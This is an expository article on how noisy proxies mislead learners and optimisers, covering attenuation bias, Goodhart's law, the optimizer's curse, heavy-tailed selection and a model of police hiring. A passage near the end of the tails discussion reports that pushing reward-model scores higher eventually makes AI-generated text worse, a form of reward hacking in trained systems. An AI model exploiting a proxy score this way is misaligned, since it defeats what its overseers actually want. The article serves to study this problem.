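# How imperfect proxies distort what an agent learns and chooses

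## Proxies, measurement error and learning from one's own data

A proxy is a recorded quantity that someone uses in place of the quantity they care about or need to know. Governments and investors use GDP per capita as a proxy for living standards, and universities use citation counts as a proxy for academic influence. Clyde (2023), in *Proxy Variables and Feedback Effects in Decision Making*, gives both as examples of imperfect numbers on which people base large decisions. Few people think either number is perfect, but many reason as if it were. Clyde shows that when people do this, even very small flaws in a proxy can lead to large errors in belief, because people's choices help produce the records they learn from.

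Suppose a woman wants to know how much an extra hour of sleep improves her alertness the next day. She wears a wristband that estimates how long she sleeps, and every afternoon she takes a short reaction test. The wristband's estimate is a proxy for the true quantity, the hours she actually sleeps. If she sleeps seven hours and the wristband shows seven and a half, the measurement error is half an hour. If she plots her test scores against the recorded hours, fits a line and takes its slope as the effect of an hour of sleep, she is using the proxy naively, because she forms her beliefs as if recorded hours were hours slept.

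### Noise in a cause and noise in an outcome

Suppose that each extra hour of sleep adds 4 points to her score. The wristband's errors make her estimate of this effect too low, even though the wristband reads too high about as often as too low. The nights with the longest recorded sleep include many on which it happened to read too high, and the nights with the shortest include many on which it read too low. The difference in recorded sleep between these nights is therefore larger than the difference in real sleep, but her test scores depend on real sleep. She divides the right gain in score by too large a gap in hours, so she concludes that each hour adds fewer than 4 points.

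The algebra is short. Let X be the true cause (hours slept), Y the outcome (the score) and W the recorded cause, with Y = α + βX + ε and W = X + U. The error U averages zero and has no connection with X or with anything else that affects Y. The slope of the best-fitting line through the records equals the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. Since U has nothing to do with Y, the covariance is just β times the variance of X. The variance of W, however, is the variance of X plus the variance of U. So:

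estimated slope = true slope × variance of the true cause ÷ variance of the recorded cause

*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) calls the ratio of the two variances the attenuation factor, and *Regression dilution bias*, which deals with medical data, calls it the reliability ratio. This ratio lies between 0 and 1, and attenuation is the shrinking of the estimate towards zero.

Suppose the woman's sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of one hour, and the wristband's error has a standard deviation of half an hour. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so the recorded variance is 1.25 and the ratio of true to recorded variance is 0.8. She will estimate that an hour of sleep is worth 3.2 points instead of 4. If sleep and error both follow a bell curve, a night recorded at two hours above her average was typically only 1.6 hours above it. More data won't correct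 her estimate, since ten years of records would only make her more confident in 3.2.

Now suppose she starts to keep a strict bedtime, and the standard deviation of her sleep falls to half an hour. The variance of her true sleep is now 0.25, the same as the variance of the error, so the ratio drops to 0.5 and her estimate drops to 2 points. The wristband is as accurate as it was before, so her estimate fell only because her behaviour changed.

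She could correct the estimate if she knew how noisy the wristband was. If she wore two such wristbands on the same nights, she could work out the variance of the error from how much their readings differed, then divide 3.2 by the ratio, 0.8, to recover the true 4. *Reflection on modern methods* covers how many people need repeat measurements for this kind of correction. But the ratio depends on the data as well as the device. If she worked out 0.8 in her irregular year and applied it to the records of her regular one, she would get 2.5 instead of 4.

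Noise in the outcome alone doesn't bias the slope. If the wristband is exact but the reaction test reads a few points too high on some days and too low on others, for reasons unconnected with sleep, the errors average out at any given length of sleep. The line keeps its slope of 4, though she needs more days to see it clearly. As *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) points out, errors in the outcome do bias the estimate when they don't behave like random noise. If she rated her own alertness, for instance, and marked herself up after the wristband showed a long night, sleep would look more useful than it is.

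The attenuation result is also limited to a single noisy cause in a straight-line relation. With a second cause in the analysis, random error can shrink an estimated effect, inflate it or leave it unchanged, as *Random measurement error* shows for cardiovascular risk factors. Suppose stress both shortens the woman's sleep and lowers her score, and she adjusts for stress but records it only roughly. She will attribute some of the damage from stress to short nights, and may overestimate the effect of sleep.

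### Selection, feedback and steady states

Data can also mislead a learner when every entry is correct. One cause is selection, where the data omit cases in a way related to what the learner wants to find out. If the woman takes her reaction test only on afternoons when she feels sluggish, her records leave out the long nights that did her good. They show low scores after both short and long nights, so sleep seems to make little difference. Clyde distinguishes selection from the problem he studies, noting that earlier economic work on naive inference mostly deals with partly missing data, whereas a proxy can distort the data even when no cases are missing.

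Feedback is the effect of an agent's choices on the data that it or its successors later learn from. The strict bedtime was an example. If the woman concludes from her first year that sleep matters less than it does, she may stop lying in at weekends. Her sleep then varies less, so the wristband's errors make up a larger share of the variation in her records. The next year's estimate is therefore even lower, which gives her even less reason to lie in.

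A process like this can settle into a steady state, in which people's beliefs lead to choices that generate data, and the data lead back to the same beliefs. In one version, which Clyde calls a proxy equilibrium, people choose what is best given beliefs they form by reading proxies naively, and their choices generate the proxy data. The learner could be one long-lived person, but Clyde has in mind a series of decision makers, each of whom has too little first-hand experience to learn from and relies on a large public data set that others' choices helped to create.

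A belief's survival in a steady state is weak evidence that it is true, even when the records are exact. Suppose a commuter can drive to work by the main road or the river road. The main road takes 40 minutes on average, and he knows this. The river road takes 30, but he believes it takes 50. So he takes the main road every morning, and every month his average is about 40 minutes, as he expected. Nothing he sees contradicts his belief about the river road, because he never drives on it.

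Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The commuter's choice is the best one given his beliefs, and his beliefs fit everything he observes, but they may be wrong about actions he doesn't take. He could find out by trying the river road, but he expects to lose ten minutes each time. If he happens to try it on the morning of an accident, he will be even more convinced that it is slower.

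The woman with the wristband makes a different kind of mistake from the commuter, whose records are accurate but incomplete. Her records are noisy, so she is wrong even about something she does every night. The two mistakes are still closely related. Clyde's published version of 2025 shows that the behaviour that can persist when proxies are arbitrarily close to perfect is the same behaviour that a version of self-confirming equilibrium allows.

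### Goodhart's law

Another line of work on proxies began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

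Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and was surprised when others took it seriously. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart's explanation is partly that people change their behaviour when a target gives them a reason to, and partly that the authorities who set a target have an incentive to show that they met it.

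Writers have since extended Goodhart's law to cover several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four and acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. They imagine a regulator who can't act directly on a goal and so favours whatever scores above some threshold on a proxy.

Noise alone can cause regressional Goodhart. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, the cases with the highest scores tend to have both a high value of the goal and an error that raised the score. The applicant with the best exam mark, for example, was probably able and probably also lucky with the questions. The highest scores therefore overstate the goal, just as the longest nights recorded by the wristband overstate how long the woman slept. The harm depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's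 law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. When extreme errors are common enough, and more common than equally extreme values of the goal, the harm is much greater, and among the top scores a higher score goes with less of the goal.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit is a poor guide to damage in the fiercest storms. This can happen because people fitted too simple a curve to ordinary cases, even though the true relation never changed, or because the world works differently at the extremes.

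Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, and the action breaks the proxy's link to the goal. In a dialogue from Lancaster University, hypothetical policymakers restrict the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth. Adversarial Goodhart arises from other agents with goals of their own. In one story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

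### Believing a proxy and maximising one

Reading a proxy can give an agent false beliefs, and maximising one can give it bad results even when its beliefs are true. The woman with the wristband rightly wants to be alert, but she goes wrong because she underrates sleep. Suppose her brother wears the same wristband but cares only about a high reading. He discovers that if he lies still for an hour after waking, the wristband counts the hour as sleep. His belief is true and his reading goes up, but he is no better rested. A more accurate estimate of what sleep does would help her, but he needs a different objective. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point about causal Goodhart, which can occur even when the person acting understands every relationship involved. For example, a teacher may raise her pupils' grades knowing that this teaches them nothing.

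This problem overlaps with the Goodhart effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant define as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. When the woman adopts her strict bedtime, she weakens the relationship between her recorded and actual sleep. But she was never trying to raise the number on the wristband, so advice about choosing better targets would not help her.

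Work on both problems often starts from the same equation, in which the proxy equals the truth plus noise, yet the economic literature on beliefs developed largely separately from the literature on Goodhart's law. Clyde presents a 2023 draft as part of the research on people who misread data and on misspecified models, meaning sets of hypotheses that don't contain the truth, and its review of related work doesn't discuss Goodhart. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, survey related research on people who misunderstand what causes what. One of their examples is a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. Clyde's decision makers, by contrast, understand what causes what but make mistakes because they trust the measurements.

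Work on Goodhart's law has mostly been about what happens to a goal under pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant write with regulation, public policy, machine learning and AI alignment in mind. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats Goodhart's law as part of the problem of delegation, in which an agent builds a more intelligent successor and has to make sure that the successor pursues the agent's goals.

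## Choosing the option with the best estimate

The option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each alternative and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The effect appears even in a single choice that doesn't change the records behind the estimates, so it doesn't depend on feedback.

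Suppose a seed company tests each new variety of wheat on one plot and records the difference between its yield and the standard variety's, in tonnes per hectare. Some plots have better soil than others, so a plot's yield is a proxy for the yield farmers would get. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors would average zero if the company tested the same variety on many plots.

Now suppose the company tests three varieties that are all exactly as good as the standard one, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one tonne. Each variety's reading averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The company expects to gain 0.85 tonnes per hectare but gains nothing. The reading is unbiased for a variety chosen before the trial, but the variety with the highest reading is likely to be the one that had the best soil. With ten equally good varieties,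 the winner's reading is 1.54 tonnes too high on average, and with thirty, 2.04 tonnes.

Real differences between the options reduce the effect, because a high estimate then depends more on the option's true value and less on error. Smith and Winkler simulated the size of this reduction and corrected an error in their results in 2007. If the three true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the company picks the best variety 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

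Shared errors also matter less than independent ones. A wet season that raises every reading by the same amount gives no variety an advantage. For three equally good varieties, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the average overestimate from 0.85 to 0.60.

### An inflated belief and a good choice

The options usually do differ. Suppose the company tests 100 varieties whose true yields follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the errors have a variance of 0.1. The readings then have a variance of 1.1, or a standard deviation of about 1.05. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's reading averages about 2.63 tonnes, while its true yield averages about 2.39.

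The company therefore overestimates its winner's yield by 0.24 tonnes. The winner is still a very good choice, because if the company had known every true yield, it would have picked a variety that averaged 2.51 tonnes, only 0.12 more.

The inflated belief does more harm when the company compares the winner with something outside the trial. If switching to a new variety costs the equivalent of 2.5 tonnes, a reading of 2.63 tonnes makes the switch look worthwhile. But the true yield for such a reading averages 2.39 tonnes, so the company would typically lose by switching.

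### Shrinking the estimates

The company can remove the inflation with Bayes' rule. Let V be a variety's true yield and m its reading. Suppose that true yields follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ², and that the error follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ² and has no connection with V. Given the reading, the probability density of a true yield v is then proportional to

exp(−(v − μ)² ÷ 2τ²) × exp(−(m − v)² ÷ 2σ²)

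The first factor reflects how common such a yield is among varieties, and the second how likely it is to produce the reading m. Their product is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its average, lies where (v − μ) ÷ τ² equals (m − v) ÷ σ². Solving for v gives

expected true yield = μ + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (m − μ)

In the trial of 100 varieties, μ is zero and the ratio in brackets is 1 ÷ 1.1, so a reading of 2.63 becomes 2.39. The same ratio shrank the estimated effect of sleep in the wristband example. The woman made a mistake there because she didn't know her estimate had been shrunk, whereas the company shrinks its readings on purpose.

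The formula doesn't need a term for the variety having won, because the readings already show which variety came first. If the assumptions hold, the shrunken estimates are right on average for whichever variety the company picks after looking at them.

When all the readings are equally accurate, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the company picks the same variety as before. Its choice can change when some readings are more accurate than others. Suppose one variety has a reading of 3 from a trial with an error variance of 1, and another has a reading of 2 from a trial with an error variance of 0.1. The formula reduces the first to 1.5 and the second to 1.82, so the company should prefer the variety with the lower reading.

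To use the formula, the company must know the average and spread of true yields and the size of the errors in each trial. True yields and errors must also both follow bell curves, and the errors must be unrelated to true yields. The company can't learn all this from the readings alone. The readings have a total variance of 1.1, which could be 1 of real variation and 0.1 of error, or 0.6 and 0.5. If the company wrongly assumed the second split, it would shrink 2.63 to 1.43, which is far too low. Testing some varieties on a second plot would show how large the errors are.

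Once the company knows how large the errors are, it can use all the readings to estimate the average and spread of true yields. This method is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that Smith and Winkler used it, and that he used it too in a paper published a year after theirs.

Other corrections don't require a view about how good varieties usually are. The company could choose a winner from one set of plots and estimate its yield from another, whose errors played no part in the choice, though each step would then use less data. In cross-fitting, the two sets also swap roles, so each is used once for choosing and once for estimating. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several such corrections for randomised experiments, partly on data modelled on an online testing platform. Cross-fitting did best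 when the treatments were similar, and the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. For moderate differences, methods that repeatedly redraw samples from the data often had low error. No method was best in every case, so an agent choosing a correction still needs some idea of how much its options differ.

### Rare, large errors

So far the errors have followed a bell curve, and the naive company has chosen well. A different kind of error can lead to a bad choice even when the average error is just as small. Suppose the company measures the yields of 1,000 varieties perfectly, but a clerk makes a mistake in 1% of the entries. Half of these mistakes add 10 tonnes and half subtract 10. True yields again have a variance of 1. Ignoring sign, the average error across all entries is 1% of 10 tonnes, or 0.1 tonnes.

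The best of 1,000 varieties has a true yield of about 3.2 on average. But the clerk will mistakenly add 10 tonnes to the readings of about five varieties, and these will rank highest. The variety chosen is therefore the best of those five or so. Allowing for chance variation in the number of errors, its true yield averages about 1.1, while its reading averages about 11.

Bell-curve errors with the same average size as the clerk's would have left the winner's true yield at about 3.2. The clerk's errors have a larger variance, because squaring an error of 10 gives it great weight, but the difference in variance explains less than half of the loss. Bell-curve errors with the clerk's variance of 1 would have left the winner's true yield at about 2.3.

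The shrinkage formula doesn't help the company here. With a variance of 1 for both yields and errors, it halves every reading, so it turns 11 into 5.5 and leaves the wrong variety in first place. The company needs to know how the errors are distributed. If it knows that the clerk's mistakes are always 10 tonnes, it can recognise a reading of 11.1 as a true yield of about 1.1 with 10 added, and pick a variety with a correct reading of about 3.2 instead. Anyone who knows wheat would do much the same by throwing out impossible yields.

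In this illustration, the size of the trial has an odd effect on the result:

| Varieties tested | Average true yield of the winner | Average true yield of the best variety |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

With ten varieties, the clerk probably won't add 10 tonnes to any of them by mistake. With 1,000, he almost certainly will, and the company gets a worse variety than it would from a trial of 100. With 10,000, he adds 10 tonnes to about fifty varieties, and the best of those fifty is fairly good.

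### Light and heavy tails

When an agent chooses from very many options, the result depends on the tails of the distributions, or how quickly extreme values and extreme errors become rare. The forum analysis *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* works out what happens as selection becomes stricter without limit. Its results later became part of *Catastrophic Goodhart* by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), which is mainly about penalties that keep a trained AI system close to its starting point. In both, each option's score is its true value plus an error independent of that value, and the agent keeps only options that score above a rising threshold.

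If the true values have a finite average and no upper limit, and the error has light enough tails, the average true value of the options above the threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. The tails are light enough if, as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t. Bell-curve errors and errors with a fixed maximum both meet this condition.

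The clerk's errors never exceed 10, so they are light-tailed. By the theorem, the seed company will therefore get excellent wheat if it tests enough varieties. But the theorem describes only the limit as the number of varieties grows, so it guarantees nothing about a test of 1,000.

Heavy-tailed errors can have the opposite result. The theorem applies when the error is subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The true values must also have a finite average, and very high values must be rarer than equally large errors by a factor that grows faster than linearly. More precisely, for some power p above 1, tᵖ times the chance of a value above t, divided by the chance of an error above t, must go to zero as t grows. Under these conditions, as the threshold rises, the average true value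 of the selected options falls back to the average of all the options. In the analysis, "catastrophic" refers to this outcome, which is no better than choosing at random.

An option can reach a high score through value, error or a mixture of both. Suppose the score is the sum of value and error, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. A score of 6 is then about 8,000 times as likely to be split 3 and 3 as to have 6 from one source and nothing from the other, so high-scoring options tend to have a lot of both. With heavy-tailed distributions, a high score is more likely to come from one source. If both probability densities are proportional to exp(−√|x|), a score of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come entirely from one source as from an equal split. If large errors are also much more common than large values, that source is nearly always error.

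If the errors are independent of the options' true values, selecting on the score is at least guaranteed to do no harm on average. Among options whose scores are all 2 too high, those that score above 10 are the ones worth more than 8, and their average value can't be lower than that of the whole group. The same holds for every other size of error.

### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the same sum of goal and error in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, but looked at the correlation between goal and score among the top scorers. As selection becomes stricter, this correlation approaches zero in their weak form of Goodhart's law and becomes negative in their strong form. They too assume that the error is independent of the goal, except in one worst-case result.

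Several results concern a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error has an exponential distribution, its chance of exceeding a level falls by the same proportion each time the level rises by a fixed amount. Once the threshold is high enough, raising it removes the same proportion of good and bad options, so the average goal of the remaining options stays constant. The correlation is then exactly zero, which is the weak form. When the error is small, this average is close to the maximum of 1, so the agent loses little.

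If the error follows a power law, its tail is much thicker. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value first rises, then falls back to what it would be without selection. At very high thresholds, every option needs an enormous error to pass, so a difference of at most 1 in the goal hardly affects which ones pass. The correlation turns negative because worse options need larger errors to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it.

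El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal may be unsafe for choosing anything narrower than about the top half. Choosing the top 1% safely might require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't hold in every case. In one example where the goal also follows a power law, the correlation turns negative only when selection narrows to about one option in four million.

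A falling correlation is also a poor guide to what the agent gains. In the wheat trial with bell-curve errors, readings and true yields have a correlation of 0.95 overall. In a very large trial, the correlation would be 0.70 among the top 1% and 0.59 among the top one in 10,000, because these varieties have similar true yields and so noise has more effect on their order. Yet the average true yield would rise from 2.5 tonnes in the first group to 3.8 in the second. Further optimisation is therefore useful in this case, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang, like *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), describe it as useless in the weak form.

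A newer set of definitions, from 2025, deals with the problem by looking at the average goal, and it allows the error to depend on the goal. It adds a benign form for cases like the wheat trial:

| Form | Defined by the correlation among top scorers | Defined by the average goal among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | No such category | The correlation approaches zero, but the average goal approaches its maximum (or grows without limit) |
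| Weak | The correlation approaches zero | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The correlation becomes negative | The average goal approaches its minimum |

The two sets of definitions can classify the same case differently. Bell-curve errors are weak under the first set and benign under the second. A bounded goal with power-law errors is strong under the first but weak under the second, since the goal's average value returns to its starting point but falls no lower. The strong form in the second set can't occur when the error is independent of the goal, because selecting on the score then never does worse than choosing at random.

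### When the error depends on the value

Without independence, that guarantee no longer holds, even if the proxy is unbiased at every level of true value. Suppose a proxy scores every good option exactly, but its errors on bad options grow with how bad they are. If an option has a negative value v, the proxy adds or subtracts v² − v with equal probability. An option worth −10 then scores either 100 or −120, which average to its true value of −10.

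Suppose good and bad options are equally common, and the chance that an option's value is more than s away from zero is e⁻ˢ. About one option in 88,000 is worth less than −10 and also wins its coin toss, which gives it a score above 100. Accurate scores above 100 are rarer by dozens of orders of magnitude. An agent that accepts only scores above 100 will therefore almost certainly choose a terrible option, and raising the threshold makes the result worse.

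The errors in this example grow enormous, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average value of the goal among the top scorers can fall without limit even without such growth. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the thickness of the error's tail changes, and the tail is thickest where the goal is worst.

Light tails don't make up for a lack of independence either. Kwa and colleagues consider true values with a standard deviation of 1 and bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2. If every option has such errors, stricter selection brings ever higher true values. But suppose the proxy is perfect for every option worth more than 1 or less than −1. To score above 20, an option worth 1 needs an error of more than 19, which is 9.5 standard deviations. An accurately measured option needs a true value above 20, which is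 20 standard deviations and far less likely. The top scorers are therefore nearly all mediocre options with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, their average true value approaches 1, because an option worth 1 needs a smaller error than an option worth 0 to reach the same score. Kwa and colleagues state that the average goes to 0, but they are still right that making the proxy more accurate for the best options limits the value the agent can get.

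Independence is most plausible when the error comes from something unrelated to the options, such as a company randomly assigning plots to varieties. It is much less plausible when someone has to judge the options. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of rating plans. Ambitious plans can do more good or more harm than modest ones and are also harder to assess, so extreme values and large errors tend to occur together. Sometimes the connection helps, since a formal proof, for example, may be both excellent and easy to check.

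There is some indirect evidence that errors aren't independent of quality in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from models that rate text according to learned human preferences mostly looked light-tailed. If the errors were also light-tailed and independent of quality, pushing for higher scores shouldn't make the text worse. Earlier experiments had found that it eventually does. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely reason, though they say the earlier models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

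A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such dependence can arise. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen. The designers test 100,000 versions of the program, but their test underestimates how fast his tastes drift. Across all versions, the test score has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's satisfaction. The version with the highest score, 61,099, provides only 986 units of satisfaction, while the best version would have provided 56,539. The test's error depends on how each version changes the user, so picking the top score favours a version whose score is far too high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but they conclude that a good overall correlation is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to maximise.

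## Police numbers and crime: when noise hides the effect of a policy

The seed company's choice of variety did not affect how noisy its readings were. But when city leaders learn from the records of earlier leaders, the less those earlier leaders varied their policy, the more of the variation in the records is error. Clyde uses a model of police hiring to show that when this happens, random noise can hide the effect of a policy completely. The equations below come from his August 2023 draft, and the version published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2025 also uses policing as an example.

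### What a leader knows and chooses

Each leader in the model first learns s, the cost of crime in her city. She then chooses x, the change in the number of police officers. The change in crime is

y = α + βx + u

where β is negative, because more police mean less crime, and u stands for everything else that affects crime. Her payoff is −sy − x²/2. She loses more from a rise in crime when s is high. She also pays for changing police numbers in either direction, and a change twice as large costs four times as much.

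If she knew β, she would expect a little more policing to gain her −βs per unit and cost her x per unit, so she would choose x = −βs, where the two are equal. Under this correct-beliefs benchmark, if crime is twice as costly in one city as in another, the first city's leader should make a change twice as large.

The cost of crime, s, follows a bell curve across cities, with standard deviation σs. The draft sets the average of s at zero, which oddly means that half the leaders gain from a rise in crime. But Clyde's slides allow any average, and the results are the same because only the spread of s matters.

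The leader doesn't know β, so she estimates it from a national data set that covers other cities and earlier years. It records crime correctly, but it records each change in police numbers as x + ε, where ε is a random error with standard deviation σε. She takes the recorded changes for the real ones and fits a line. By the attenuation formula, her estimate of β is

b = β × variance of x ÷ (variance of x + σε²)

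and she chooses x = −bs. Random error in the crime figures as well would make no difference, as Clyde notes, since noise in an outcome leaves the slope alone.

The model also assumes that s is unrelated to u. If leaders hired more officers whenever they expected crime to rise, their data would mislead them even without noise.

### Proxy equilibrium

In a proxy equilibrium, naive beliefs and the best choices given them sustain each other, but this definition is incomplete. If records are perfect and no leader ever hires anyone, the data contain no city that hired, so a leader can't use them to estimate what hiring does.

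Clyde fills the gap with small random departures from the best choice, which game theorists call trembles. He first considers leaders who take every action with some positive probability, but for whom the probability of taking actions that look worse than the best one is tiny. He then lets this tiny probability shrink to zero. A behaviour is a proxy equilibrium if the leaders' behaviour approaches it under at least one pattern of shrinking trembles.

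### Three steady states

Suppose every leader responds to the cost of crime in proportion, so that x = ks. The number k is the strength of the response, and its correct value is −β. The variance of x is then k²σs², which gives the estimate

b = β × k²σs² ÷ (k²σs² + σε²)

A leader who holds this belief responds with a strength of −b. In a steady state, this has to be the same k that produced the data:

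k = −β × k²σs² ÷ (k²σs² + σε²)

One solution is k = 0, where leaders never change police numbers. To find the others, divide both sides by k and rearrange:

k² + βk + σε² ÷ σs² = 0

k = [−β ± √(β² − 4σε² ÷ σs²)] ÷ 2

These two solutions exist only if |β| ≥ 2σε ÷ σs, because otherwise the number under the square root is negative. Clyde shows that there are no other steady states with a linear response. He doesn't look for nonlinear ones, because they are hard to characterise.

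If β = −1, σs = 1, σε = 0.1 and one unit of x is 100 officers, leaders who knew the truth would make changes with a standard deviation of 100 officers, and the records are typically wrong by about 10. The square root is then √0.96, or about 0.980, so the three steady responses are 0, 0.010 and 0.990, while the correct response is 1.

When the response is strong (0.990), errors make up about 1% of the variance in the records, and leaders underestimate the effect of policing by about 1%. When it is weak (0.010), errors make up about 99% of the variance, and leaders detect only 1% of the effect. When there is no response, errors make up all of the variance, so leaders conclude that police have no effect on crime.

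The payoffs differ just as widely. If s averages zero, the strong response gives leaders 99.99% of what they could gain by responding correctly, the weak response gives them 2%, and no response gives them nothing.

This is the same loop as with the wristband and the strict bedtime. Leaders who vary police numbers less leave noisier records, so the next leaders have even less reason to vary them.

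The steady state with no response exists however small σε is, as long as it isn't zero. If police numbers never change, every recorded change is an error, even if the records are off by only one officer in a city of thousands. But with perfect records, a tiny accidental change in police numbers would reveal their true effect. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the strong response approaches the correct one and the weak response approaches zero, while the steady state with no response remains.

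### How leaders get into the trap

The existence of a steady state doesn't tell us whether leaders would ever reach it. The calculations in this part and the next are not Clyde's, but they use his equations. Suppose each generation of leaders learns only from the records of the generation before. In the example, if one generation responds with strength k, the next responds with

k² ÷ (k² + 0.01)

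A generation that responds at half the correct strength, 0.5, is followed by generations at 0.962, 0.989 and 0.990. Much weaker starting responses also recover, unless they are below about 0.010:

| Generation | Starting at 0.020 | Starting at 0.011 | Starting at 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.0080 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.014 | 0.0064 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.019 | 0.0041 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.037 | 0.0017 |
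| 5 | 0.990 | 0.118 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 0.990 | 0.581 | 0.0000 |
| 7 | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.0000 |
| 8 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.0000 |

Leaders whose response is exactly at the weak level, 0.0101 to four decimal places, will stay there, but any slight increase leads them to 0.990 and any slight decrease leads them to zero. They fall into the trap only if they are already changing police numbers very little, with a standard deviation of about one officer.

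The next generation can learn as much from a bad early policy as from a sensible one. Leaders with a response of −0.5 cut police where crime is most costly, but this creates as much variation in police numbers as a response of 0.5.

When the noise is small, the dividing line is close to σε² ÷ (|β|σs²), so halving the noise moves it about four times closer to zero. Larger noise is much more dangerous:

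| Standard deviation of the error | Weak response (dividing line) | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | None | None |

In the last row, the response shrinks towards zero from any starting point. Suppose the first generation knows the truth and responds with strength 1. The next generation reads the records naively, underestimates the effect by about a quarter, and responds with strength 0.74. A statistician who looked only at the first set of records would see ordinary attenuation. Over the next seven generations, the response falls to 0.60, 0.50, 0.41, 0.32, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.04, so by the ninth generation leaders are doing almost nothing.

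### How leaders get out

Police numbers also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the cost of crime. Several officers may retire in the same month, or a training class may start late. Suppose these changes have variance τ² and no connection with s or u. They affect crime just as deliberate changes do, so they help leaders to learn the effect. The steady-state equation becomes

k = −β × (k²σs² + τ²) ÷ (k²σs² + τ² + σε²)

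Clyde has this equation in his appendix, where the extra variance represents the trembles. Zero is no longer a solution, but the trap can survive as a very small response. To find out when, multiply out and drop the terms in k³ and τ²k, which are negligible when k and the noise are small. This leaves

|β|σs²k² − σε²k + |β|τ² = 0

which has a solution only if σε⁴ is at least 4β²σs²τ². The trap therefore disappears once τ² exceeds roughly

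σε⁴ ÷ (4β²σs²)

In the example this variance is 0.000025, or 0.0000253 if no terms are dropped from the equation. The standard deviation is 0.005, or half an officer, so accidental changes one-twentieth as large as the errors in the records are enough to remove the trap.

If τ² is 0.00002, just below the limit, leaders can still get stuck at a response of about 0.003. If it is 0.00003, leaders who begin with no response respond slightly more in each generation. Their response takes eleven generations to pass 0.010 but reaches 0.94 by the sixteenth. If accidental changes have a standard deviation of one officer, the response reaches 0.98 in six generations.

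Accidental changes in police numbers help much less when the noise is large. With an error of 0.6 and accidental changes that have a standard deviation of 10 officers, leaders who start in the trap end up with a response of only about 0.03.

Limited data can also free leaders from the trap. The model assumes that they have enough records for chance patterns to cancel out. With n records and no real changes in police numbers, the estimated effect would typically differ from zero by the standard deviation of u divided by σε√n. If the standard deviation of u is 1 and there are 10,000 records, the typical error is 0.1. Leaders who all read the same data would act on this chance estimate, and a response of 0.1 is ten times what they need to escape. With a million records, the typical error would fall to 0.01, so more data makes the trap harder to escape.

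Clyde's result therefore shows that leaders can hold false beliefs however accurate their records are, but not that leaders with accurate records are likely to be badly wrong. For them to be badly wrong, they would have to start out doing almost nothing, and almost nothing else could be changing police numbers. His definition allows this because it lets the trembles shrink to zero while the noise stays the same, but real accidental changes don't shrink to zero. The trap is more dangerous when errors in the records are about as large as the real changes.

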